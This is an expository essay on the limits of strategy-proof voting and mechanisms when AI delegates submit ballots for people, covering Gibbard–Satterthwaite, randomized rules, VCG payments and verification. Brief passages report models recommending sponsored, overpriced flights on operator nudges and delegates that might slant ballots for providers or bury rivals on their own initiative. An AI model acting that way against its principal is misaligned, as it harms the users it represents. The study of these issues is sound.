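# Limits of strategy-proof preference aggregation when AI delegates report for humans

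## People, their AI delegates and the voting rule

Preference aggregation is the task of turning what several people want into one decision for all of them. Towns do this when they elect a mayor, and committees do it when they set a date. Social choice theory, the field that studies such procedures, took its mathematical form with Kenneth Arrow's doctoral thesis in 1951. A long-standing problem in the field is that voters can sometimes get a better result by misstating what they want. A procedure is *strategy-proof* if misstating preferences never gets a voter a better result. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem showed in the 1970s that hardly any acceptable procedure is strategy-proof when there are three or more options.

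Until recently, people nearly always filled in their own ballots or had another human do it for them. An AI delegate is an AI system that turns what a person tells it, or what it has learned about that person, into a ballot, a bid or some other report. The person is its principal, and the company or body that builds or runs it is the provider. Such systems now exist. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website whose agents interview users and then rank statements for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that gave each of 746 people an agent to speak for them about an AI safety budget. We need both mathematics and evidence to determine how much the old theorems still permit when the ballots come from delegates, and both require a few exact definitions.

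### Ballots and rules

Suppose each voter can rank the options from best to worst, without ties. The ranking a voter submits is their ballot, which may differ from their true ranking. A profile is the full list of ballots, one for each voter. A voting rule is a function that takes any profile and returns one winning option. Some rules return a lottery over options instead. If two options tie under the rule, a priority order fixed in advance picks the winner. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) treats this order as part of the election, because without it nobody could say whether a given misreport benefits the voter.

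Four rules come up again and again.

- Plurality gives one point to the option at the top of each ballot, and the option with the most points wins.
- Borda, with *m* options, gives *m* − 1 points to the top option on a ballot, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last.
- Instant-runoff voting (the single transferable vote with one winner) counts first places, removes the option with the fewest, moves those ballots to their next remaining option, and repeats until one option is left.
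- Copeland compares the options in pairs. An option earns a point for every rival that a majority ranks below it and half a point for every tie.

The choice of voting rule can change the winner even when everybody votes honestly. In an example from *Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss, 2012), nine people choose one drink for lunch. Four Dutchmen rank milk, wine, beer; three Germans rank beer, wine, milk; two Frenchmen rank wine, beer, milk. Plurality elects milk with four votes. Instant-runoff removes wine first, and beer then beats milk by five to four. Copeland elects wine, which a majority prefers to beer (six to three) and to milk (five to four). Borda also elects wine, with 11 points against 8 for each of the others.

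### When a misreport pays

Write $f$ for the voting rule, $P_i$ for the true ranking of voter $i$, and $P_{-i}$ for the ballots of everyone else. A manipulation is a false ballot $Q_i$ that gives voter $i$ an outcome they truly prefer:

$$f(Q_i, P_{-i}) \succ_i f(P_i, P_{-i}),$$

where $\succ_i$ means "voter $i$ truly prefers". The rule is strategy-proof if no such $Q_i$ exists, for any voter, any true ranking and any ballots of the others.

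Strategy-proofness is a very strong guarantee, as Brandt and colleagues point out, because lying doesn't help even a voter who knows every other ballot in advance. But a rule fails the test if just one voter has a reason to lie in just one profile, so you can't infer from a failure how often voters could gain by lying or how much they would gain.

In a Borda election with three voters and four options, each ballot gives the options 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from top to bottom. Voter 1 truly ranks them a, b, c, d, while voters 2 and 3 truly rank them b, a, c, d. If everyone votes honestly, b wins with 8 points and a comes second with 7.

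Two of b's 8 points come from voter 1's ballot. So voter 1 reports a, c, d, b, moving b from second place to last, and a wins by 7 to 6. This tactic, usually called burying, lowers b's score and leaves a's unchanged.

Voters 2 and 3 can bury a in turn. If both report b, c, d, a, then a falls to 3 points and c rises to 6, level with b. If the priority order favours c, then c wins even though all three voters actually rank it third, below both a and b.

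| Ballots | a | b | c | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | b wins |
| Voter 1 buries b | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | a wins |
| Voter 1 buries b, voter 2 buries a | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | b wins |
| Voter 1 buries b, voters 2 and 3 bury a | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | b and c tie |

In the third row, either voter 2 or voter 3 could have put b back in first place by acting alone. The trouble arises because both use the same strategy.

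Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) tell a similar fable in *AI's War on Manipulation*, with 209 voters. Nearly all of them favour B or L, and 202 rank the third option, U, last. Honest Borda ballots would elect B with 307 points to L's 306. Instead, every supporter of B and of L ranks the other side's favourite last, and U wins with 216 points. The numbers were chosen to make the point, but no voter acts foolishly given what they expect the others to do.

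### Two reports instead of one

In all of this the voter fills in the ballot. With a delegate in between there are two reports. Principal $i$ first tells the delegate something, $t_i$. The delegate, which we can treat as a function $\pi_i$, turns that into a ballot $\pi_i(t_i)$. The winner is then

$$f(\pi_1(t_1), \dots, \pi_n(t_n)).$$

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, calls this arrangement the delegation stack and defines it for any mechanism, meaning any procedure that turns participants' messages into an outcome, including auctions. For voting, we can treat the rule and all the delegates together as one function, the delegated rule, which maps what principals say to what gets chosen.

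When a delegate votes for someone, "honest" can mean that the voter tells her delegate her true ranking, or that the ballot matches that ranking. Voter 1's true ranking is a, b, c, d, but the ballot a, c, d, b serves her best. If her delegate merely copies the ranking she gives it, she has to lie to it to get that ballot. If it instead looks for the ballot that serves her best, she can give it her true ranking and it will submit a, c, d, b. The ballot and the winner are the same in both cases, so someone who inspects only the ballots can't tell whether the voter or the delegate misreported her ranking.

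The first report can be an interview, written instructions, or a record of past choices, rather than a ranking, and the delegate infers from it what its principal likes. People seem to be poor judges of which kind of report works better for them. In the experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects could hand their decisions to an AI that used their written prompt or to one that used data on their choices. Among subjects for whom one AI was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not distinguishable from guessing. 82% of subjects picked the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

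### Who can bend the reports

A principal can distort the first report by lying, and also simply by saying little. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model the quieter option. Each principal has a position $\theta$ on a scale. The delegate starts from a prior $\mu$, its idea of what people in general want, and after hearing from the principal it expresses, on average,

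$$\lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\mu,$$

where $\lambda$ grows from 0 to 1 as the principal reveals more. With $\theta = 80$, $\mu = 50$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the delegate speaks for someone at 65. Revealing more costs effort, and in the model revealing everything costs infinitely much, so a principal whose view differs from the prior never gets an exact representative.

How much people choose to reveal depends on who else is taking part. When the group decision is the average of two delegates' positions and the principals are on opposite sides of the prior, each has a reason to reveal more because the other does. When they are on the same side, each can rely on the other's disclosure and reveal less. These results are for two people deciding on a single number. The model also lets principals withhold information but not lie, so it leaves out the more serious kind of manipulation.

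The delegate is another source of distortion, and there is disagreement about what it should do. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a standard based on outcomes. A delegate may use different words from its principal, but it is a good representative if its behaviour, passed through the decision procedure, leads on average to results worth the same to the participants as those the principal's own behaviour would have produced. Suppose voter 1 would vote sincerely. A delegate that meets this standard votes a, b, c, d, and b wins. A *loyal* delegate, which submits the best report it can make for its principal, votes a, c, d, b, and a wins. Both delegates could fairly be called faithful to her, even though they elect different options.

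An AI delegate may also serve its provider's interests over its user's. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish agents that a platform company controls and designs to act in its own interest from "agent advocates" that answer only to their users. They expect platform agents to be the default because platforms already have the users, data and money. Theirs is a position paper without measurements, but there is some evidence from shopping that models will follow a provider's instructions against the user's interests. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues tested 23 models and found that most recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the operator's instructions gently nudged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* also tried four short counter-instructions, and the strongest cut the rate of sponsored recommendations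 by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models. But users have to suspect the nudge before they bother with a counter-instruction, and bias in a ballot is harder to spot than an overpriced flight.

Nobody has shown a provider slanting votes in this way. It is still a concern because a provider that adjusts its model can shift every ballot the model fills in, whereas a principal who lies changes only one. Dube acknowledges that a delegate run by a platform may serve the platform, but leaves open the problem of certifying loyalty.

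### What delegates change and what they leave alone

Most obviously, AI delegates make it easy to look for a manipulation. Four options allow 24 ballots. In the Borda election above, voter 1's delegate can run the count for all 24 and find that exactly two of them elect a outright. Few people would do this by hand before a vote. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use the same kind of exhaustive search to determine the correct answers in their test of machine voters. Faliszewski and Procaccia argued in 2010 that software agents have the patience and computing power to look for manipulations, and no moral obligation to refrain.

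Computing power doesn't help a voter manipulate the result unless she has some idea of how the others will vote. Suppose voters 2 and 3 had truly ranked b, c, d, a. If voter 1 had then voted honestly, b, her second choice, would have won easily with 8 points. If she had buried b, b and c would have tied, and a would still have lost. Burying therefore depends on predicting other people's preferences, and delegates may do this better than people do, since language models can partly predict what a given person will say. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports figures from Park and colleagues, who measured agents' predictions against how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means the agent predicts a person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do. Agents built from interviews scored 0.83 on a general social survey, and agents that knew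 only demographic facts scored 0.74.

I wouldn't lean on those numbers too hard, and the evidence gives reason not to.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from people's background and earlier survey answers, then checked them against answers the same people gave later. The personas came closer to the overall spread of opinion but remained limited at predicting individuals. That is a serious weakness for someone trying to manipulate a committee of three, but a manipulator in a large electorate mostly needs to know the spread of opinion. A provider whose delegates serve many voters in the same election may not have to predict anything, because those voters have already told its delegates what they want.

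Many voters may also rely on copies of one model. In the lunch vote under plurality, a single German who names wine instead of beer doesn't change the result, since milk still leads with four votes. If all three Germans name wine, it beats milk, their last choice, by five votes to four. Three people would have to arrange this, but three copies of one model, given the same preferences and information, might do it without communicating. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models agree with one another more than they agree with the truth, and that this is worse among larger models and among models from the same company.

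Similarity between delegates can also hurt the voters who use them. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that the forces that help AI agents when they gain by all taking the same action may handicap them when they gain by taking different ones. Voters 2 and 3 in the Borda election gain by acting differently, because they need exactly one of them to bury a. Two identical delegates that reason identically would either both bury a or both not do so.

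None of this changes the voting rule, which counts a ballot the same way whoever filled it in. Any profitable misreport available to a delegate was also available to its principal, even if she would never have found it. Under a strategy-proof rule, a loyal delegate that knows its principal's true ranking can do no better than to submit it, however fast it computes and however much it knows about the other voters. If principals report rankings and each delegate always gives the same answer to the same report, the delegated rule is also a function from rankings to a winner, so it remains within the scope of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

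## What the impossibility theorems rule out and what they leave open

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the best-known result in social choice theory, assumes that people report their true rankings. Arrow studied procedures that combine everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group. He required a procedure to work for any rankings people might hold, and to rank x above y whenever everyone does. He also required the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions, meaning that one person's preferences always become the group's. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If one person ranks a, b, c, another b, c, a and another c, a, b, then majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Lederer (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*, notes that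 Arrow deliberately left out the "game aspects" of voting, which arise because people may gain by misreporting what they want.

People have known about strategic voting for a long time. Jean-Charles de Borda said in 1784 that his Borda count was "only intended for the honest men". Lederer cites an estimate by Mellon that at least 10% of voters in the United Kingdom's 2019 general election chose a party that wasn't their favourite, because they thought it had a better chance of winning.

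### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

By the 1960s several theorists suspected that every reasonable voting procedure sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences, and Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved it. As stated in Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), the theorem covers voting rules that accept any ranking from any voter and elect a single option without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win.

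Whether the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies depends on how many candidates can win, not how many are on the ballot. Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, mention local elections in Philadelphia where three candidates stayed on their ballots although they couldn't take office. If only two of the three candidates on a ballot can win, a majority vote between those two is still strategy-proof.

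Mossel and Rácz also list every strategy-proof rule, and there are only two kinds. One kind elects the option that a fixed voter ranks highest within a fixed set. The other has exactly two possible winners, and moving the winning option up a ballot never makes it lose.

### A proof for two voters

The argument for two voters fits on a page. It follows the approach of *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018), which covers any number of voters. Suppose a rule is strategy-proof and any option can win.

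We first show that *a* wins whenever both voters rank it first. We start from a profile in which *a* wins and switch the voters, one at a time, to new rankings with *a* on top. If a switch made *a* lose, a voter whose true ranking was the new one would gain by reporting the old one, so *a* must still win after each switch.

Now let voter 1 rank a first and b second, while voter 2 ranks b first and a second. The winner must be a or b. If it were anything else, voter 1 could put b on top of her ballot, both ballots would then have b first, and b would win, which she prefers. Suppose the winner is a. (If it is b, exchange the two voters and the two options in what follows.)

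Suppose voter 2 moves a to the bottom of his ballot and keeps b on top. This can't make b win, because then he would have gained by submitting this ballot when he truly ranked a second. Nor can it make some other option win, since voter 1 could again get b instead by putting it on top. So a still wins. Voter 2 now ranks a last and would gain from any other result, so no ballot of his can change the result. Voter 1 can also rearrange everything below a on her own ballot without making a lose, because otherwise she would gain by returning to her earlier ballot. Therefore a wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first, whatever voter 2 does.

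The argument so far would work with two options. With three or more, for any option x other than a, there is an option y different from both. The same argument, applied to x and y instead of a and b, shows that either voter 1 gets x whenever she ranks it first or voter 2 gets y whenever he ranks it first. The second is impossible, because if voter 1 ranked a first and voter 2 ranked y first, both a and y would have to win. So voter 1 gets x as well, and since x could be any other option, she is a dictator. With only two options there is no y, which is why the theorem doesn't rule out majority voting.

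For more voters, Ninjbat calls a group decisive if an option wins whenever all the group's members rank it first. The group of all voters is decisive. Ninjbat shows that when one member is split off from a decisive group, either that member alone or the rest of the group is decisive. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive voter.

Gibbard's original proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem uses Arrow's theorem. He took a strategy-proof rule and built a group ranking from it, placing x above y if x wins when every voter moves those two options to the top of their ballot. This ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators, so there must be a dictator. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow 2026) also derives the result from Arrow's theorem, in a computer-checked proof.

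### Why longer reports don't help

Rankings are a crude way to describe what somebody wants. An AI delegate can read a ten-page letter or interview its principal for an hour, and one might hope that the theorem only bites because ordinary ballots hold so little. Unfortunately, Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, had already dealt with this. His main theorem isn't about ballots. It concerns game forms, which are functions

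$$g : S_1 \times \dots \times S_n \to X,$$

where $S_i$ is the set of things participant $i$ can do, which he calls strategies, and $X$ is the set of outcomes. A strategy can be a ranking, a letter or a bid. It can also be a complete plan for a conversation, fixing what the participant would answer to each question that might come up. As Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, explains, every procedure without chance in which people's plans determine an outcome fits this description.

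A strategy is dominant for a participant if it serves her at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that if at least three outcomes are possible, and every participant has a dominant strategy for every ranking of the outcomes she might hold, then one participant is a dictator who can force any of the outcomes.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can be extended from ballots to game forms by placing a loyal delegate between each participant and the procedure. The participant gives the delegate a ranking, and the delegate plays a dominant strategy for that ranking. This arrangement is a voting rule, and it is strategy-proof because no other ranking could lead the delegate to play anything better for the participant. Every outcome of the original procedure is still possible, because it occurs when everyone ranks it first. The theorem therefore applies, so one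 participant is a dictator.

Suppose a housing cooperative has an AI system interview each of its 30 members for an hour, and a model then reads all the transcripts and picks one of three building sites. The interviews show how strongly members feel, which rankings leave out, and this may well improve the choice. But if each site can win, no single member can dictate the result, and the same transcripts always lead to the same site, then at least one member could have preferences for which no way of answering is best regardless of what the others answer.

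Vlek points out that a game form doesn't define which action honestly expresses which ranking, so somebody has to specify this before we can call anything a lie. That's easy for ballots, but in an interview two quite different answers may both be sincere. Whatever we count as the honest interview, the theorem still implies that some member will sometimes do better with a different one.

### Leaving part of the choice to chance

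Language models often give different answers to the same input, and a voting rule may deliberately use a lottery. In both cases, the outcome is a probability for each option. A voter's ranking of the options doesn't always determine which lottery she prefers. Someone who ranks a first, b second and c third might prefer either b for certain or a coin toss between a and c. In his 1977 paper, Gibbard therefore gives each voter a utility for each option and treats a rule as strategy-proof only if no misreport can raise a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit her ranking.

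Some randomized rules are strategy-proof. One is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and selects its top option. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them, using the ballots already cast. Your ballot then matters only through how you ranked those two options, and misreporting their order can only help the one you like less.

Gibbard called these examples unattractive and then proved that there is nothing much better. Every strategy-proof rule $d$ has the form

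$$d = \alpha_1 d_1 + \dots + \alpha_m d_m,$$

where the positive weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$ add up to 1 and each $d_k$ is either *unilateral*, so that only one voter's ballot affects it, or *duple*, so that only two fixed options can ever win under it. In effect, chance picks a voter and ignores everyone else, or picks two options and discards the rest. Not every such mixture works. A unilateral rule that elected its voter's last choice would obviously invite lies.

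In the lunch vote, four Dutchmen rank the drinks milk, wine, beer; three Germans rank them beer, wine, milk; and two Frenchmen rank them wine, beer, milk. Random dictatorship elects milk with probability 4/9, beer with 3/9 and wine with 2/9. Nobody can gain by naming a drink that isn't their favourite, but the most likely winner is milk, which five of the nine people rank last. The random pair rule does better here, electing wine with probability 2/3 and beer with 1/3.

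It does worse in the Borda election with three voters. All three rank c below both a and b, yet c wins whenever the draw pairs it with d, which happens one time in six. Gibbard proved, with credit to Hugo Sonnenschein, that the only strategy-proof rules that never choose an option when everyone prefers some other option to it are mixtures of dictatorships. These rules draw one voter's ballot from the hat, possibly with unequal chances.

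Drawing one ballot at random and choosing that person's favourite is strategy-proof, but it can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. If two people each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 0.9, the draw gives each of them 0.5 on average, while the compromise would give both 0.9. If a rule must never choose a lottery that everybody would swap for another, the only strategy-proof rule is an ordinary dictatorship. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer) describes strategy-proof lotteries as "either indecisive or unfair", though *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* (Procaccia, 2010) examines how closely they can imitate ordinary voting rules.

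Allowing longer reports doesn't help when the outcome depends partly on chance, just as it doesn't help without chance. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the analysis to game forms in which each participant has finitely many strategies. There are only finitely many texts under any maximum length, so the analysis also covers a model that reads length-limited reports and then samples its answer.

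### Ways out and what they cost

Majority voting between two options is the simplest strategy-proof rule that treats everyone equally. If the lunch party has to choose between beer and milk, beer wins by five to four, and no one can gain by voting for the drink they like less. But somebody has to choose the two options. Voting on more options a pair at a time doesn't solve this, because a voter can then gain by voting dishonestly. For example, the three voters whose majorities go in a circle have rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. If they vote honestly on a against b, and then on the winner against c, a wins the first round and c wins the second. The voter who ranks a, b, c likes c least. If she votes for b in the first round instead, b wins both rounds and she gets her second choice. Whoever sets the order of the votes has even more power, because they can make any of the three options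 win if everyone votes honestly.

With more than two options, strategy-proof rules exist if people's preferences have enough structure. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The median rule orders the voters' favourites along the line and elects the middle one. The lunch vote fits this pattern, with wine between milk and beer. Of the nine favourites, four are milk, two are wine and three are beer, so the fifth is wine, which wins. The Germans would prefer beer, but they are already at the beer end of the line, so naming anything else could only move the result towards milk. A voter can move the median only by reporting a favourite on the other side of it, which moves it away from her real favourite.

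The median rule is strategy-proof only if the preferences really are single-peaked. Suppose a woman who ranks beer first, milk second and wine last replaces one of the Frenchmen. The favourites are now four milks, one wine and four beers, so the median is still wine, her last choice. If she names milk instead of beer, milk wins, which she prefers to wine. Lederer credits Hervé Moulin with working out in 1980 which rules are strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences. Electing the third favourite from the left also works, though it favours people on the left.

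Payments are another way out. William Vickrey studied them for auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, in 1971 and 1973, for public projects such as bridges, as Milgrom (2012), in *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms*, recounts. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, people report how much each option is worth to them in money. The option with the highest total wins, and everyone pays for whatever loss their presence causes the others. Nath, in *CS 6001*, a set of lecture slides, writes the payment as

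$$p_i = \max_{a} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*),$$

where $v_j(a)$ is the value that person $j$ reports for option $a$, and $a^*$ is the option chosen. The first term is the most the others could have had without person $i$, and the second is what they get now.

Suppose three neighbours are deciding what to do with a shared yard, and report these values in euros.

| | Garden | Playground | Parking |
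|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Cem | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 14 | 8 |

The playground wins. Without Ben, the garden would have won by €10 to €7, so his report costs the others €3, and he pays that amount. Ann and Cem don't change the result and pay nothing. Ann would have preferred the garden, and could get it by claiming that it's worth €15 to her. But she would then have to pay the €10 that the playground is worth to Ben and Cem, which would leave her with no net gain. If she reports honestly, she gets a playground worth €4 to her and pays nothing.

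Subtract the payment from what person $i$ gets out of the chosen option and you have

$$v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*) \; - \; \max_{a} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a).$$

Person $i$'s report cannot change the last term. The rest is the group's total value, which the mechanism already maximises if $i$ reports the truth.

This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that people could rank the outcomes in any order. Here an outcome is an option together with a bill for each person, and nobody prefers a larger bill for the same option, so some rankings can't occur. One drawback is that people with more money to spend have more influence. Ben's €3 also has to go to someone outside the group, since returning it in the wrong way would give people a new reason to misreport. The guarantee covers only people who act alone, because neighbours who exaggerate together can sometimes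 get the option they want without paying.

Some theorists have tried to avoid the impossibility results by dropping the assumption that a rule elects exactly one option. If two options have equal support, picking either seems arbitrary, so the rule could return both. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz showed in 2000 that this gains little. Whether a voter benefits from lying now depends on how she compares sets of winners. Suppose an optimist judges a set by the option in it she likes best, and a pessimist by the one she likes least. If there are at least three options, each option can win on its own, and neither kind of voter can ever gain by lying, then there is one voter whose favourite is always in the winning set. For example, a rule that returns every option that anybody ranks first meets these conditions, and it always includes every voter's favourite. At lunch it would return milk, beer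 and wine without settling which to drink. Lederer notes that weaker standards of strategy-proofness do allow attractive set-valued rules. But somebody still has to pick a final winner from the set, and Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule with ties is manipulable without including the way it breaks them.

### Which assumptions an AI delegate could relax

A delegate can restrict what appears on the ballot without changing what its principal wants. Suppose a group uses the median rule to choose a drink for lunch, and every delegate converts its principal's views into a single-peaked ranking on a line with wine between beer and milk. A woman who ranks beer first, milk second and wine last can't express that ranking, so her delegate reports beer as her favourite. She still gets wine, and she would still do better by telling her delegate that milk is her favourite. Delegates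 could be more useful before anyone has chosen a rule. If they interviewed people about an issue and found that nearly everyone's preferences were single-peaked along one line, the organisers would have a good reason to use the median.

Delegates could also cut a long list of options down to two and let their principals vote on those. The final vote would be strategy-proof, but the całe procedure wouldn't be unless the shortlist ignored principals' preferences, because principals could otherwise gain by influencing which two options reach the vote. Gibbard's theorem for game forms covers both stages together.

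I think delegates could help most in practice with mechanisms that use payments, because few people could say what each of two hundred options is worth to them in euros. A delegate could estimate these values from conversations or past purchases. But the organisers would still have to adopt such a mechanism, and principals would have to let software spend their money.

The theorems also require honesty to be the best choice whatever the others do. A weaker requirement is that the ballots form an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing their ballot while the others keep theirs. Packel reports mixed results from this approach in *Power Structure and Cardinality Restrictions for Paretian Social Choice Rules*. Rules that aren't dictatorial, and even some that treat all voters alike, may be possible if the ballots only have to form a strong equilibrium, in which no group can gain by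 changing its ballots together. Other weak conditions still tend to produce rules that are undemocratic or very indecisive. Delegates might find equilibria that people would miss, but if there are several equilibria, the delegates would all have to settle on the same one.

Another hope, that honest voting is best on average for someone who doesn't know how the others will vote, is less reliable with delegates. Vlek gives ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why people don't manipulate even when they could, and quotes a remark that this ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". A delegate that predicts other people's ballots and tests every possible ballot against them removes much of the ignorance and stupidity. A provider could build in integrity by making a delegate that submits exactly the ranking its principal gives it, but the principal could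 still lie to it.

### Checking reports against a record

All of these theorems assume that a voter can submit any ranking she likes and nobody can tell whether it's true. This is the assumption that delegates could change the most, since they leave records. Economists speak of *partial verification* when some lies are detectable and others aren't. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont set up the standard model in 1986. Let $M(P_i)$ be the set of rankings that a voter whose true ranking is $P_i$ can submit without getting caught. Honesty is then safe if

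$$f(P_i, P_{-i}) \succeq_i f(Q_i, P_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } Q_i \text{ in } M(P_i),$$

where $\succeq_i$ means "is at least as good for voter $i$ as". If $M(P_i)$ contains every ranking, we're back with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If it contains only the truth, every rule passes.

When evidence verifies only part of people's preferences, whether a voting rule is strategy-proof depends on whether the evidence covers what the rule counts. Plurality counts only first choices, so it would be strategy-proof if reliable evidence established everyone's first choice, even if people lied about the rest of their rankings. In the lunch example, the Germans couldn't falsely report wine as their first choice to keep milk from winning.

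Borda requires more evidence to prevent manipulation. In the election with three voters, voter 1 truly ranks a, b, c, d, and only the ballots a, c, d, b and a, d, c, b make a win outright. Evidence that she prefers b to d would rule out both. However, she could still submit a, c, b, d, which leaves a and b tied on 7 points, and a would win if the priority order favours it. Preventing this would also require evidence that she prefers b to c.

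Borda isn't the only rule that is sensitive to small lies. The theorem still applies in full even if the evidence is good enough to catch any lie bigger than swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot. Suppose no voter can ever gain from such a swap, and that swapping x and y, with x directly above y, changes the winner. A voter who truly ranks x above y can't prefer the new winner, and a voter who truly ranks y above x can't prefer the old one. The two voters' rankings differ only in the order of x and y, so the winner must have changed from x to y. Any bigger lie can be built from a series of these swaps, each lifting an option past a neighbour that the voter truly prefers to it. Whenever the winner changes along the way, it changes to something the voter likes less. So no voter gains from a bigger lie either, which makes the rule fully strategy-proof, and if at least three options can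 win, it has a dictator. Gabriel Carroll and Shin Sato published general results of this kind in 2012 and 2013.

Mossel and Rácz prove a similar result about how often small misreports benefit a voter. They draw each voter's ranking uniformly at random. Unless the rule is close to one that nobody can manipulate, the probability that some voter can gain by rearranging at most four neighbouring options is at least an inverse polynomial in the numbers of voters and options. Their bound is extremely small and they don't think it's tight, so we can infer little from it about real elections.

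A log of a principal's conversations with her delegate can show whether the delegate passed on what she told it, so it could expose a delegate that slants ballots for its provider or buries a rival on its own initiative. But it can't show that she told the delegate the truth. If she knows the log will count, what she says to the delegate is itself a strategy in Gibbard's sense, and she can choose her words as carefully as she would fill in a ballot.

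Evidence that people produced for other reasons is harder to fake. Years of beer orders are better evidence of someone's preferences than a statement made on the day of the vote. But this evidence works best the first time organisers use it. Once people expect their orders to count, they can order with the vote in mind, and the evidence stays reliable only to the extent that doing so is expensive. People can also withhold evidence. The model by Chen and colleagues, in which principals can stay silent but can't lie, is itself a case of partial verification. Organisers would need a policy for principals with no record. If they accept these ballots unchecked, anyone who wants to lie will make sure to have no record. If they refuse them, people who never used a delegate or wanted to keep their conversations private lose their vote.

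## Whether it pays to tell your own delegate the truth

A log can prove what a voter told her delegate, but she may have had a good reason to lie, depending on what the delegate does with her answer. Economists studied an imaginary delegate of this kind in the 1970s because they needed one for a proof.

### The delegate inside the revelation principle

The proof concerns any procedure in which people's choices lead to an outcome, such as an auction or a negotiation. Suppose the participants have reached an equilibrium, so nobody can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Some of those strategies may involve lying. According to the *revelation principle*, a second procedure always exists that leads to the same outcomes and has an equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth.

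Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), proves this by imagining a trustworthy mediator. Each participant tells the mediator everything in confidence. The mediator works out which lie each of them would have told in the original procedure and tells it for them. If someone could gain by deceiving the mediator, she could also have gained in the original procedure by telling a different lie, so the original lies would not have been an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits Gibbard's 1973 paper on voting with the first version of the principle, and several economists with later extending it to people who are uncertain about one another.

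An example in Myerson's lecture shows what the mediator achieves. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller, and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values equally likely. Both report a value, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two reports. If the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of $0 expects $30 from honesty, since the price will be $10 or $50. If he claims $80 instead, he has an even chance of selling at $90, which is worth $45, so he lies. A buyer with a value of $100 still does best to be honest, because she would rather pay $90 than go without.

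Now suppose the seller's delegate reports $80 whatever he tells it. He no longer has any reason to lie to it, and every outcome is the same as before. He and the buyer still fail to trade when the object is worth nothing to him and $20 to the buyer.

The mediator was only a device for proving theorems. Dube points out that the proof assumes several things designers rarely have, including the equilibrium itself and a trusted party to carry out the plan, and argues that AI delegates now supply them. But unlike the mediator in the proof, a real delegate may have different goals from its principal.

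### Why the voting theorem still applies

For voting, the revelation principle might seem to conflict with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If every voter has a delegate that lies whenever lying helps her, she would seem to have no reason to lie to it.

The delegated rule combines the voting rule and the delegates into one function $F$ from what the principals say to the winner. If the principals report rankings, at least three options can win under $F$, and $F$ has no dictator, then the theorem applies to $F$ as it would to any other voting rule. So for some preferences, some principal gains by lying to her delegate. This holds however clever the delegates are, even if they read everyone's reports and negotiate, because the result still depends only on what the principals said. The delegates could make $F$ strategy-proof by ignoring their principals or by ensuring that only two options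 can ever win, but few people would want such a delegate.

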